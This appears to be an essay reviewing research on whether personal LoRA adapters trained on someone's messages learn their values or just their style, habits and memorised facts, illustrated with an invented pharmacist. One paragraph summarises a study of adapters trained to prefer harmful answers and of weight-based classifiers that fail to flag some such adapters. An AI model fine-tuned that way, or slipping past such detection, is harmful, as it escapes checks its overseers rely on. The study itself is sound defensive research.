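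Eight 16-bit numbers can hold up to 128 bits. A ranking of Schwartz's ten values would take about 22 bits, so it would fit easily, but so would a list of favourite tags. If a few numbers are enough to capture how users differ on a task, then they differ in simple ways, but this doesn't show what the numbers represent. A number can predict very well without representing a value, as shoe size predicts which shoes will fit someone.

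Someone's values should also affect more than one kind of decision. LINEUP learns its shared parts and fits its eight numbers separately for each task, and Sui and colleagues leave transfer between tasks to future work. If the numbers for film tags also helped predict how the same person rated products, they would be more likely to represent something general.

### Generating an adapter from someone's texts

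Another way to share what a system learns from many people is to train a network that takes in a person's texts and outputs an adapter for them. Researchers call this a hypernetwork. In one designed for phones, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, first turn up to eight of a user's past texts into a single list of numbers. For each matrix in the new adapter, a small network reduces this list to 16 coefficients and uses them to mix 16 learned matrices, roughly like this:

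M = c₁M₁ + c₂M₂ + … + c₁₆M₁₆

This narrow step is called a bottleneck. Each matrix has its own 16 coefficients, so a user probably gets more than a thousand in total, and the bottleneck's width doesn't show that people differ in only 16 ways. Every experiment used a width of 16, so the results don't show whether a narrower or wider bottleneck would work better.

The generated adapters used information about the individual. In one test, a small Gemma model wrote Amazon reviews, and the researchers scored each from 0 to 100 on how many words it shared with the user's real review. A single adapter for all users scored 33.06, and the generated adapters scored 34.08. When the researchers generated each adapter from a different user's texts, the score fell to 31.93, below the score without personalisation.

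Ordinary personal adapters scored 33.27 in this test, but they had just eight examples and two training steps. When Sui and colleagues tested a different hypernetwork on users with long histories, it got 52.1% of film tags right, compared with 61.9% for private adapters. These results are compatible because knowing how other people differ helps when there is little data about someone, while a long history can contain details that a hypernetwork misses.

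Augenstein and colleagues warn that their method would work poorly for an "iconoclastic" user, because it relies on new users resembling those in the training data or falling between them. If the pharmacist were devoted to her children and unusually fond of risk, a hypernetwork might give her the adapter of a more typical mother. This resembles the problem of selecting a type of person the base model can already portray.

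Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, use a simpler design. Everyone shares the same A and B, and each user gets a short list of numbers, z, that goes between them:

ΔW = B diag(z) A

Each number in z strengthens, weakens or reverses one of the adapter's directions. A small network, called an encoder, estimates z from a few of the user's past conversations. The researchers train the encoder with one set of a user's conversations and score the resulting adapter on another set. They also penalize storing too much information about the first set in z, so that z is less likely to include details that matter only to those conversations.

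This penalty raised word overlap with the target answers from 0.268 to 0.416 on one benchmark with a single past conversation per user. Each user's own z worked better than another user's z or the average z. When the researchers gradually changed one user's z into another's, the model's answers became less suited to the first user and more suited to the second.

The gains were smaller on PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with chatbots. With one past conversation, Chen and colleagues' method scored 4.28 for how well the content suited the user, compared with 4.11 for putting the conversation in the prompt. With eight conversations, prompting scored slightly higher, 5.84 to 5.79.

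A penalty on information could help keep an adapter from storing a bus timetable that appears in only one conversation. But it doesn't favour values over style. A habit of writing short, blunt messages takes few bits to store and helps predict everything the person writes, so z is likely to include it. These designs give some support to Gwern's claim that a model needs little information to capture how people differ, but so far only for differences in how people write, how they tag films and how they like a chatbot to answer them.

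### Training an adapter on one value

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) trained a separate adapter for each of the 19 values in a version of Schwartz's theory, instead of looking for values in people's adapters. The training data came from dilemmas written by a language model, with pairs of answers in which only one expressed the value strongly. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other.

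Training on pairs of answers to the same dilemma avoids much of the problem with training on someone's messages. Both answers share a topic, so learning about the topic does little to separate them, and training mostly rewards whatever makes one answer express the value more. The pharmacist's messages don't come with a second version in which she is equally blunt but puts money first.

To answer as a particular person, the system combines the adapters for the two values that matter most to that person's question. It multiplies how important each value is to the person, relative to their own average, by how relevant a language model judges it to be. Suppose the pharmacist asks about a better-paid job with a long commute:

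| Value | Importance to her | Relevance to the question | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for people close to her | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Security | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Wealth | −0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |

The system would apply the adapters for caring and security. It can also name these values in the prompt and tell the model to give less weight to wealth.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested this on 152 value profiles from real people's questionnaires, using Llama-3.1-8B. Another language model rated how strongly each answer expressed each relevant value, and they correlated these ratings with the person's profile:

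| Method | Average correlation with the person's values |
|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 |
| Demographic facts in the prompt | 0.133 |
| The whole value profile in the prompt | 0.292 |
| Only the relevant values in the prompt | 0.372 |
| Value adapters alone | 0.377 |
| Value adapters and relevant values in the prompt | 0.522 |

A LoRA adapter can make a model's advice express a chosen value about as well as naming the value in the prompt does, and doing both works better than doing either alone. The adapters contain no information about the 152 people, whose values the researchers took from a questionnaire. The researchers also did not try to predict anyone's choices, so their results are evidence about how well an adapter expresses a value.

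It is less certain how well the adapters express values to a human reader. Answers that express a value tend to use its vocabulary, and both the adapters and the automatic rater may have relied on those words. People rated answers made by prompting, but none from the adapters. On a scale from 1 to 6, they scored the intended values only 0.19 points higher in the prompted answers than in ordinary ones, and their ratings correlated at 0.48 with the automatic ones.

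Steering worked least well for people who put power, achievement or wealth first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these values conflict with the helpful, cautious character that chatbot training produces. The pharmacist's twin might therefore be more accurate than a twin of someone devoted to their career, but part of its apparent devotion to family might come from the base model.

These 19 adapters could serve as reference points for interpreting a personal one. If the pharmacist's adapter changed the model in a similar way to the adapter for caring, the pharmacist's adapter might have learned something similar. Nobody appears to have tried this, and research on the geometry of adapters suggests that the comparison could be misleading.

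### Can the weights reveal what an adapter was trained for?

The standard way to take an adapter apart is singular value decomposition, which EDITORS used to find directions that carry content. For a rank-8 adapter, it gives up to eight parts, each with an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₈u₈v₈ᵀ

Researchers decompose the product BA, rather than B and A separately, because different pairs of matrices can produce the same adapter. For example, doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves BA unchanged.

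Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested whether these parts reveal what an adapter was trained to do, using 38 adapters for a small Llama model. Some were trained in the ordinary way on good answers. Others were trained using DPO with the preferences reversed, so that the model learned to prefer either harmful or unhelpful answers. Paul built a third group directly from steering vectors, without any training.

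A simple classifier perfectly separated every pair of categories, including the harmful and unhelpful DPO adapters. The direction of the weight changes was much more informative than their size, which mainly reflected how long training had lasted.

This result is promising, but the test was easy and included only two to five adapters from each category. The DPO adapters of each kind shared the same settings, including the random seed, and differed mainly in training time, so the test adapters closely resembled the ones the classifier had learned from. The harmful and unhelpful adapters also came from different sets of conversations, so the classifier may have recognised the subject matter instead of the objective. In the pharmacist's case, a classifier could similarly recognise that an adapter was trained on texts about hospital shifts without detecting what it had learned about her priorities.

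The method failed completely on adapters made a different way. A classifier trained to separate DPO adapters from healthy ones rated every adapter built from steering vectors as less suspicious than every DPO adapter. The steering adapters made the model produce gibberish, so they may not be a fair test of other training methods. Still, the result is a reason to be careful when comparing the pharmacist's adapter, which was trained to predict her messages, with value adapters trained by DPO. Differences in training method could hide a shared value or make unrelated adapters look alike.

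Paul also trained classifiers on the model's internal activity while it processed text, and these identified the training objective perfectly at every layer. But the directions the classifiers used were nearly perpendicular to the main directions in the weights. The closest match scored 0.098, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. This makes sense because each layer transforms the changes made by earlier layers, so researchers can't work out what an adapter does to a model's activity from its largest weight changes alone.

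### When a "moral" component isn't about morality

Even if the pharmacist's adapter strengthened a part of the model that earlier work had labelled "moral" or "caring", the label might be wrong. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) investigated such labels in 14 models without personal adapters. The study looked for attention heads (the parts of a model that carry information between tokens) that affected how the model completed sentences like "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally".

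They then tested the same heads on judgments about prudence, manners, taste and evidence. The heads accounted for the same share of the effect there as they did for morality (a ratio of 1.00). Removing them typically weakened the preference for the better option by 23% on moral questions and 28% on the others. These heads seem to help the model judge whether something is good or bad by almost any standard.

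Many "moral" features found with sparse autoencoders were even less informative, because they responded mostly to the word "morally". They were 70 to 99% as active on phrases such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as on real moral questions. Removing the word from the moral questions reduced the features' activity to between 1 and 33% of its earlier level.

The models could still tell moral questions from other kinds, agreeing with human annotators 81 to 92% of the time when asked what sort of matter a phrase concerned. In eight of the models, Liga and colleagues found a direction associated with moral words. Removing it, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, usually weakened moral judgments by 2 to 11% and affected other judgments less. So these models contained some specifically moral information, but it played only a small part in their judgments.

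One kind of goodness can also affect a model's judgment of another. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, had models rate the grammar of sentences about good and bad deeds. People's grammar ratings were almost unrelated to the morality of the deeds. But Qwen2.5-7B gave the grammatical sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" an average grammar rating of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10.

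The same model's ratings of objects' worth correlated at 0.73 with people's moral ratings of the deed in the sentence, more than twice as strongly as with real prices. Large commercial models mostly kept morality and grammar separate, but several smaller models and some larger open ones mixed morality with price. The influence ran mainly from morality to the other ratings, since the models' moral ratings closely matched people's and hardly depended on grammar or price.

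In a model like this, a direction meant to measure how much the pharmacist cares about money might partly measure moral approval. Her adapter could shift the model along that direction because she writes warmly about her daughters, even if it contained nothing about how she weighs them against extra pay. Researchers would need to check the direction on examples where money and morality vary separately, as Cho and colleagues did.

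### What each method can prove

Singular value decomposition of an adapter's weights shows where the adapter changes the model and how strongly, but not what each direction means. To interpret the directions, researchers need to see what happens when the model processes text.

They can run the same text through the model with and without the adapter and compare the internal activity. Any difference must come from the adapter, but in the pharmacist's case much of it would probably reflect her missing capitals and short sentences. A second comparison could remove some of this. Let d(home) be the difference the adapter makes when the model processes an offer of a shift with the children at home, and d(away) the difference when they are at their father's:

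effect of the children = d(home) − d(away)

Anything the adapter adds equally in both cases cancels out. What remains shows how the adapter changes the model's response to the children being at home, or perhaps only to the word "home". Repeating the comparison with many wordings would help rule that out.

To test whether a direction affects the model's answers, researchers can remove it. If d is a direction of length 1 and x is the model's activity, they remove or reverse the direction like this:

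removed: x − (x · d)d

reversed: x − 2(x · d)d

If removing the direction makes the model stop refusing shifts but it still writes like the pharmacist, the direction affects the refusals and isn't just part of her style. This wouldn't show that the direction represents her family, since the model might need it to refuse anything. Researchers should also test unrelated decisions and remove random directions for comparison.

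Removing directions can work well, but not always. Sui and colleagues predicted how removing a shared direction from a user's adapter would affect the model's loss, with correlations above 0.998, but they tested only two users per task. Cho and colleagues found that removing a direction gave unreliable results in their validation tests, so they reversed it instead. Reversing the moral direction in one layer raised the correlation between Qwen's price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. But reversal pushes a model towards the opposite of a concept, so it is a less direct test of what the model does without that concept.

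Newer methods translate a model's activity into words. Liga and colleagues used one that estimates, at each layer, which words the model is likely to produce next. In the models they tested, the probability of moral words distinguished moral questions from others very well, even when the prompt didn't mention morality. Anthropic trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text, using what it calls natural language autoencoders. It says that understanding models' inner workings in plain language makes unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect.

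A translation is much easier to understand than a list of directions, and could suggest explanations nobody had thought to test. But a fluent translation can be wrong. If the model's activity represented only "mother refuses evening work", a translator might add "because she wants to be with her children", since that is the most likely reason. Researchers would also have to translate the base model's activity on the same text to learn what the pharmacist's adapter contributes, because that translation might already mention children.

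For the pharmacist's adapter, a translation would therefore be a starting point for other tests. If her daughters appeared in the translation whenever the model turned down a shift, researchers could remove the corresponding direction and see whether the model also became more likely to accept the job with the long commute.

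## What evidence would separate values from style, memory and habit?

Examining the weights may suggest whether the pharmacist's adapter has encoded her values, her habits, her style or the facts in her messages. To confirm it, researchers would need questions on which these explanations predict different answers, and other models to compare with hers. Nobody has run a full study like this on personal adapters, though researchers have tried many of its parts.

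### Agreement isn't enough

Nobody can observe a value directly, so psychologists infer it from questionnaires, ratings or behaviour. The resulting score has construct validity if it reflects the value it is meant to measure. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that every score depends partly on the trait and partly on the method of measuring it. They describe a 1934 study in which schoolchildren judged one another's courtesy and honesty, and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The judgments of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with the judgments of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy on the word test. The children may mostly have been judging how much they liked each other.

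A multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of correlations between several traits, each measured in several ways. Campbell and Fiske look for four things in it:

1. Different methods of measuring the same trait agree.
2. They agree more strongly than different traits measured by different methods do.
3. They also agree more strongly than different traits measured by the same method do.
4. The traits go together in much the same pattern whichever method researchers use.

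In another of their examples, interviews and a checklist were both meant to measure people's attitudes to their boss, but the two sets of results correlated at −0.10, so it's doubtful that the interviews measured that attitude. This makes the interviews poor evidence of a general attitude to authority, even though attitudes to father and boss correlated at 0.64 in them.

Researchers would need many people to build such a matrix for adapters, because the correlations are calculated across people. Suppose fifty people each have a personal adapter. Researchers score how much each adapted model favours family and how much it favours tradition, once from its choices and once from its free text, and they score the people's own later decisions for the same two values. In an invented example, the family scores from the adapters' choices might correlate at 0.45 with the people's decisions about family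 and at 0.15 with their decisions about tradition, which would be promising. But if the family and tradition scores from the free text correlated at 0.70 with each other and hardly at all with the people's decisions, those scores would probably reflect something else, such as how warmly a person writes.

Campbell and Fiske also put reliability and validity on one scale, with reliability as agreement between very similar measurements and validity as agreement between very different ones. Predicting the pharmacist's reply to a forty-first text about a shift is close to the reliability end, while predicting whether she takes a better-paid job with a long commute is much closer to the validity end.

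Researchers have already used the matrix on prompted language models. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) compared models' scores on two questionnaires about the same five traits, and required matching traits to correlate more strongly than different ones by an average of at least 0.40. But two questionnaires are rather similar methods. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) also included open-ended answers, and ran 360 tests on models playing set characters. The first requirement, agreement between methods, held in 99% of the tests, but the first three requirements held together in only 68%. So a model can easily look consistent if researchers check only for agreement. These tests also don't show whether the character resembles a real person.

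*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) compared prompted twins with the people they were meant to represent. The twins were 68 to 72% accurate across 17 tasks, about as good as earlier twins of the same people. But on single questions, the correlations between people's answers and their twins' answers were mostly below 0.30, and no better than chance for about half the tasks. In personality questionnaires, no twins passed a test of whether each question reflects its trait to the same degree in twins as in people. Many questions reflected their traits more strongly in the twins.

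Zhang and Ma also warn that describing someone as 65 years old may lead a model to assume they are retired, in poor health or on a low income. A persona such as the devoted mother similarly carries assumptions. The fourth requirement could reveal them, because the assumed qualities would be more strongly correlated across a set of twins than across people.

### Measuring what is specific to one person

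To find how much of the accuracy of the pharmacist's adapter is specific to her, researchers can compare it with donor adapters, meaning adapters trained on other people. They give the same questions to her adapter and to several donors, then calculate:

person-specific gain = (own accuracy − mean donor accuracy) / (retest ceiling − mean donor accuracy)

With invented figures of 68% for her adapter, 62% for the donors and 82% for her retest ceiling:

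(68 − 62) / (82 − 62) = 6 / 20 = 30%

Her adapter closes 30% of the gap between other people's adapters and her own consistency. Averaging over several other people's adapters makes the result depend less on any one of them. Chen and colleagues averaged over five randomly chosen users.

The ratio becomes unstable when the donors score close to the ceiling. If the donors scored 80% and her adapter 81%, that one-point lead would count as a 50% gain. Researchers should therefore pick questions that people answer differently, and also report the lead in points.

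The 30% would also be very uncertain if it came from one person. On each question, the adapter's lead lies between −1, when it is wrong and every donor is right, and 1, when it alone is right. Suppose this lead has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 questions, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × 0.5 / √100 ≈ 0.098

The true lead could be anywhere from about −4 to 16 points, and the gain anywhere from −19% to 79%. Reducing the margin of error to 3 points would take almost 1,100 questions, which is a lot to ask of one person.

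Testing fifty people on 100 questions each would be more practical. If the true lead varies between people with a standard deviation of 8 points, the margin for the average lead is:

1.96 × √(0.08² / 50 + 0.5² / 5,000) ≈ 0.026

The average lead would then be between 3.4 and 8.6 points, and the gain between 17% and 43%. The range would be slightly wider after allowing for errors in the ceiling and in the donors' accuracy. Asking the same fifty people more questions would hardly narrow it, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between people. The average also wouldn't show whether the pharmacist's own adapter was any good.

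Training adds some randomness too. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, trained one model twice with the same settings and random seed, and got accuracies of 74.5% and 73.5%. Researchers would need to train each adapter several times before taking a lead of one or two percentage points seriously.

### Choosing the donors

A random donor makes a weak comparison. If the donor is a student who writes mostly about football, the pharmacist's adapter may score higher just because its training text included the word "shift".

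Romanova and colleagues measured how much this matters. Their model put news articles into 15 categories after reading a compressed record of six of the user's earlier articles. It was a shared model that reads a person's history, not a set of personal adapters, but the problem of choosing donors is the same. They changed only the history:

| History | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
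| Articles from several other users, matched to the user's by category and text | 78.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, in a separate model trained without histories | 77.1% |

The user's own history beat a random user's by 10.1 points. Most of that lead came from the random user's history misleading the model, since the model trained without any history was only 2.3 points behind. Topic explained much of the rest. When the researchers replaced the articles with their six category labels, the user's own labels still beat a random user's by 8.7 points. The user's own history beat the matched articles by only 0.9 points.

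The lead over a similar user was also larger for people in the training data, at 3.2 points, than for people outside it, at 0.65 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A model can learn to use a history just to identify the person. When Romanova and colleagues trained a model with each user's history swapped for another person's, keeping the pairings fixed, it scored 78.9%, almost as much as with the right histories.

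Removing the history from a model trained with one lowered its score by 4.8 points, about twice its lead over a model trained without one. Switching off the pharmacist's adapter could exaggerate its contribution in the same way, because the base model may never have been trained to answer this sort of question. A fairer comparison is with an adapter trained on many other people's answers to such questions.

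*Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) has the best donor test of true personal adapters so far. On film tags, an adapter trained on the user's own history raised accuracy by 12.7 points, while one trained on another user's history raised it by 1.2. Much of that difference came from a few people with long histories, who also contributed many of the questions. When every user counted equally, the gains were 3.0 and 1.0 points. On news categories and headlines, personal adapters added less than a point across all the questions. In a small film-tagging test on users outside the training data, Romanova and colleagues found no advantage to using a person's own history over other people's. So even for film tags, the evidence that a model learns something specific to an ordinary user is fairly weak.

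*WASP* (2026) counts a result as personal only if the model does at least as well with the user's own history as it does with another user's history and with no history. Requiring both comparisons is sensible, but ties count as successes, so a useless adapter would pass on easy questions. The same study found that adapters generated by a rival method were almost identical across users, with a similarity of 0.998 out of 1. Swapping in another user's adapter would reveal this, because it would do just as well as the user's own.

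The pharmacist's study could compare her adapter with adapters trained on several kinds of donor. Other pharmacists of her age with two children would show how much her adapter relies on a stereotype, and people who text like her would show how much it relies on style. A composite donor, made up of messages from dozens of people, each matched in topic to one of hers, would show how much it relies on subject matter. However, her adapter might beat the composite's just because one coherent person wrote all her messages.

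Donors can also be too similar. If another mother ranks family and money exactly as the pharmacist does, both adapters may encode that ranking, and the gain will then be zero. Person-specific gain measures only what is distinctive about the pharmacist, and she may share many of her values with other people. The most useful donor is probably someone with the same job, family and texting style who is known to take the extra shifts because she prefers the money.

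### Tests that separate the explanations

Researchers could use a language model to remove the pharmacist's style before training, much as Wang and colleagues turned novels into plain statements. The model would rewrite "sorry cant tonight x" as "She declined the shift", and researchers would train a new adapter on the rewritten text. If the new adapter has no lead over the donors, the original lead came from style. Researchers should also check that the rewriting model hasn't added reasons she never gave. Some details are hard to classify, such as the "x" for a kiss, which might be pure habit or might show that she was sorry to say no.

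To test for memory, researchers can delete training messages that closely resemble the test questions. Romanova and colleagues instead dropped the 9.7% of test articles that most resembled the user's history. The lead over a similar user went from 3.6 to 3.7 points, so near-copies didn't explain it. The pharmacist's case is harder, because deleting every text about evening shifts would also delete the evidence of a habit. It would be better to delete one fact at a time, such as every mention of the last bus, and see which answers change.

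In a fixed-choice test, the model has to choose "accept" or "refuse", so sounding like the person it was trained on doesn't improve its score. But an adapter trained on casual texts might give neither answer, and a careless scoring program can turn that into a false result. One such program lowered the accuracy of one of Romanova and colleagues' designs by 4.5 points and left another unchanged. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the two options, provided they also swap the order of the options.

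Testing in a new domain is the most demanding check. An adapter trained only on messages about work would have to predict what she does about her mother's care, a school or a loan. The prompted models in Li and colleagues' study mostly failed at this. Of the four explanations, only a value gives a clear reason to expect a lead over donors when the new questions are also fixed-choice. A team that can run only one test should probably use fixed-choice questions in a new domain.

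Training on older messages and testing on newer ones prevents the adapter from seeing remarks the pharmacist made after the decision. *PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) trained on online discussions up to 2022 and tested on discussions from 2023 and 2024. Style and habits can also last for years, so predicting later messages isn't by itself evidence that the adapter has captured values. A change in her life is more informative. *The Pull of the Past* (Neal, Wood and colleagues, 2011) cites research which found that when people moved house, their old habits weakened and they started acting more on their goals. If the pharmacist moved to a hospital where managers plan shifts a month ahead, nothing would trigger her five o'clock habit.

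### When habit and value point apart

Neal and colleagues also separated the two directly in an experiment. They gave popcorn to 98 people watching film trailers in a campus cinema and to 60 people watching music videos in a meeting room. Some of the popcorn was fresh and some was a week old. In the cinema, people who seldom ate popcorn there ate about 30 percentage points less of the box when it was stale. People with a strong cinema-popcorn habit ate about 63% of the box whether it was fresh or stale, though they disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else did. In the meeting room, people with the same habit ate 23 percentage points less of the box when it was stale.

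The cinema result is uncertain. People with strong habits ate about 10 points less when the popcorn was stale, but the sample was too small to distinguish this from no difference or a difference of 20 points. But a second experiment supports the explanation. When people in the cinema had to eat with the hand they didn't normally use, those with strong habits also ate less of the stale popcorn.

For the pharmacist, the five o'clock text is the familiar setting, like the cinema in the popcorn study, and an email a week ahead is the unfamiliar one, like the meeting room. An evening when her children are with their father is like the stale popcorn, because refusing the shift no longer gets her what she wants. Researchers would need to offer her real shifts by text and by email and record her answers before scoring the adapter. If she refuses the five o'clock text even when the children are away,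 an accurate adapter should predict that refusal, and it would be wrong to mark it down for learning her habit. Its answer to the email would show whether it has also learned the value.

The change in incentive has to be big enough. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that deliberate actions look like habits if an experiment doesn't reduce an outcome's value enough. For example, if the children come home at eight, the pharmacist still gains an hour with them by refusing, so her refusal proves little. Researchers also can't easily create suitable habits. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments, run between 2011 and 2016, that tried to produce habits in the laboratory through repetition. All five failed, so the study would have to use habits that people already have.

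Another test uses a choice between two values that the training data never compares directly. Suppose the pharmacist's record shows that she puts family above money and money above status, but includes no choice between family and status. If her ranking is consistent, she should put family above status. An adapter that has learned the ranking could predict this, while one that has learned only her separate responses would have no example to repeat. Researchers would still have to ask her to make the choice, preferably twice, because people sometimes form a preference on the spot instead of following a ranking.

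Finally, researchers can remove parts of the adapter. If one part encodes the value of family, removing it should change her predicted choices about shifts, commuting and schools together. Training a new adapter with that part blocked from the start, as Wang and colleagues did with content, shows whether that part was necessary. Either change can instead break the model. When Romanova and colleagues gave histories to a model trained without them, it produced no valid answers, and they had to abandon that comparison.

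The table shows the results we would expect if the adapter relied on values, style, memory or habit alone. "Lead" means how much better the adapter matches the person's answers than donors do. The answers are free text in every test except the fixed-choice one, so matching the person's wording earns some credit in those tests.

| Test | Value | Habit | Style | Memorised content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
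| Train on style-neutral rewrites | Lead remains | Lead remains | Lead disappears | Lead remains |
| Remove near-duplicates of test items | Lead remains | Lead may shrink | Lead remains | Lead disappears |
| Compare with donors who write alike | Lead remains | Lead remains | Lead disappears | Lead remains |
| Use a fixed-choice format | Lead remains | Lead remains | Lead disappears | Lead remains |
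| Test in a new domain | Lead remains | Lead disappears | Lead remains in wording only | Lead mostly disappears |
| Train on old data and test on new | Lead remains | Lead lasts as long as the routine | Lead remains | Lead shrinks as facts change |
| Change incentives | Choice follows the priority | Usual response continues | Wording matches, whatever the choice | Old answer returns |
| Make two values compete | Trade-off is right | No usual response applies | Wording matches, whatever the choice | Right only if the person wrote about it |
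| Remove part of the adapter | Related choices change across domains | Responses to one kind of situation change | Only wording changes | Particular facts disappear |

The table has no row for donors matched on demographics because they test for a stereotype, which could produce any of these patterns. A real adapter will probably contain a mixture of values, style, memory and habit. It might lose half its lead after the style-neutral rewrites and most of the rest in a new domain. The small lead that remained would be the best estimate of how much it had learned about her values.

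### What training adds to a prompt

Even a convincing result might not require an adapter. A model with the pharmacist's messages in its prompt might do just as well, so the study should include one, with the same messages and the same questions. It needs donors too, since anybody's messages could help a model understand what sort of answers to give:

contribution of training = (own adapter − donor adapters) − (own prompt − donor prompts)

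If the adapters scored 68% and 62%, and the prompted models 66% and 62%, training would have contributed 2 points.

Romanova and colleagues made this kind of comparison by giving a model with no extra training the same histories in plain text. The model scored 2.3 points higher with the user's own history than with a similar user's, compared with 3.6 points higher for the trained system. So a model could get more than half of the lead just from reading the text.

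Training a LoRA looked better than giving the model a written summary in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which come closer to testing values than most. They used Change My View, an online forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. The models had to pick out the successful reply from dozens of others. On an average of four ranking measures, a Llama model scored 26.6 with no information about the person, 27.1 with a written summary of their past discussions and 31.2 with a LoRA adapter trained on those discussions. A Qwen model scored 27.9, 26.8 and 30.2 in the same three conditions.

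What persuades someone surely depends partly on what they care about. But the adapter was trained to pick successful replies and the summary involved no such training, so some of the improvement may come from skill at the task. Zhang and colleagues found that performance fell when they substituted other users' histories, which suggests that their full system used something about the individual. The sample was also small, with 41 authors and 133 test posts.

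### Evaluating a model of one person

Most people don't have an archive of essays to test a twin on. *Screencasts could be scalable data + evals for single-user emulation (Guardian Angels)*, a reply to Gwern's essay, proposes recording the user's screen instead. Its author built an app that captures the screen and webcam four times a second, along with the user's typing and clicks. A model could be given part of a session and tested on predicting which of ten posts the user will open, or which sections of an article they will read. A year of recordings would cost less than $150 to store. The author had collected only about eight hours and had no results.

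The recordings would provide thousands of real choices without anyone having to label them or ask one person 1,100 questions, and they would be easy to split by time. But clicking on a post is a very small decision and often a habit. A model could predict very accurately that the pharmacist opens anything about swimming lessons without being able to predict what she would give up for her daughters. Gwern's objection that everyday records are too predictable also applies here, so the recordings would be more useful if they included the rare occasions when she compared job adverts or looked up care homes.

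*Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) tested a written description of how a person thinks, called a behavioural specification. The study split the autobiographies of 14 historical figures in half. A language model turned each first half into a specification of about 5,000 words, and another model used it to predict how the person would respond to situations in the second half. Five language models scored the predictions from 1 to 5. For the nine people the model had the least prior information about, the specification raised the average score by 0.68 points, while putting the whole first half in the prompt raised it by 0.91.

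The study also gave the model other people's specifications. In this comparison, the person's own specification raised scores by 0.35 points, a randomly chosen wrong one raised them by 0.15, and a deliberately mismatched one lowered them by 0.25. The person's own specification therefore scored 0.20 points higher than the random one and 0.60 points higher than the mismatched one.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with the person. Refusing to answer earned the lowest score, and adding the specification and a list of facts cut hedging and refusals from 41.2% of answers to 0.4%. Any text that makes a model more willing to guess will improve scores under this rule. An autobiography is also an easy case for a time split, because its author usually looks back on their whole life from one moment, with one set of attitudes.

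Gulaya found that the specification helped most when a question required applying the person's way of thinking to something new, and could make answers worse when the question only required a fact. Tests of adapters could separate questions in the same way. If an adapter did well only on the factual questions, that would suggest it had memorized facts about the person more than it had learned their values.

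Gwern doubts that public benchmarks are much use here. He thinks the only meaningful evaluation is to follow one user over a long time and have that user judge the model. He suggests tracking how well the model predicts the user's text, how accurate it is, how often the user endorses its output, how much they edit its drafts and how much they lose through its mistakes.

He is right that the user's judgment is indispensable, since only the user can say which priorities they would stand by on reflection. Long-term use would also include decisions with real consequences. But several of his measures, like the training, would mostly reward style. For example, the pharmacist will edit a draft less if it already leaves out the capitals. Her endorsement could also be misleading. After a year of accepting the twin's suggestions, she might agree with it because it had changed her.

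A long trial with a single user can have controls. For some decisions each week, the pharmacist could write down her own choice before seeing any suggestions. She could then rate suggestions from her adapter, a donor adapter and a prompted model, all rewritten in the same plain style and shown in random order. A month later, she could review the decisions where she and her adapter disagreed, without being told which choice had been hers. If she often preferred the adapter's choice, that would be better evidence that it had captured her values than a high rate of agreement on the day.

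### What could still be wrong after a full pass

Explanations other than her values would remain even if the adapter beat well-matched donors on fixed-choice questions in new domains, followed changes in incentives and predicted how she trades one value against another.

Her choices might come from a stable trait that isn't a value. If she hates upheaval, she would turn down a sudden shift, a new job and a move for her mother, whenever she was asked and whatever the format of the question. Comparing the adapter's scores with measures of other traits could reveal this, but only for traits that someone thought to measure. A lasting circumstance could also explain her choices. If she has a bad back and never mentions it, she may avoid late shifts, long drives and heavy housework for a reason unrelated to her children.

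A belief can also look like a value. Perhaps she refuses evening work because she thinks children do badly at school when their mother is out in the evening. If she read convincing evidence that this was false, she might start accepting evening shifts while caring about her daughters as much as before. The tests would detect this only if they included a question in which the belief was false.

The adapter could have learned many separate responses that happen to cover every domain in the test. Each new domain makes this less likely, though no finite set of questions rules it out. The adapter could also have learned to answer like a type of mother that the donors didn't represent. Her choices would match the pharmacist's on every question in the test but differ on some question the researchers didn't ask.

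Her behaviour alone also can't show which of her choices were mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, so the researchers have to ask her. If she looks back over two years of refusing shifts and says she was too tired to think and wishes she had taken half of them, then an adapter that predicted every refusal has learned her behaviour without learning what she values.

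## Would an adapter that predicts a person also share their values?

Suppose the pharmacist's adapter passes every test, including fixed-choice questions about parts of her life it wasn't trained on. She might then let it reply to her manager, sort her post and manage her savings. Whether that would be wise depends on how the model uses its accurate picture of her. The evidence on this is mostly arguments, plus a few experiments on prompted models and models trained on many people's preferences.

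### An ally by definition

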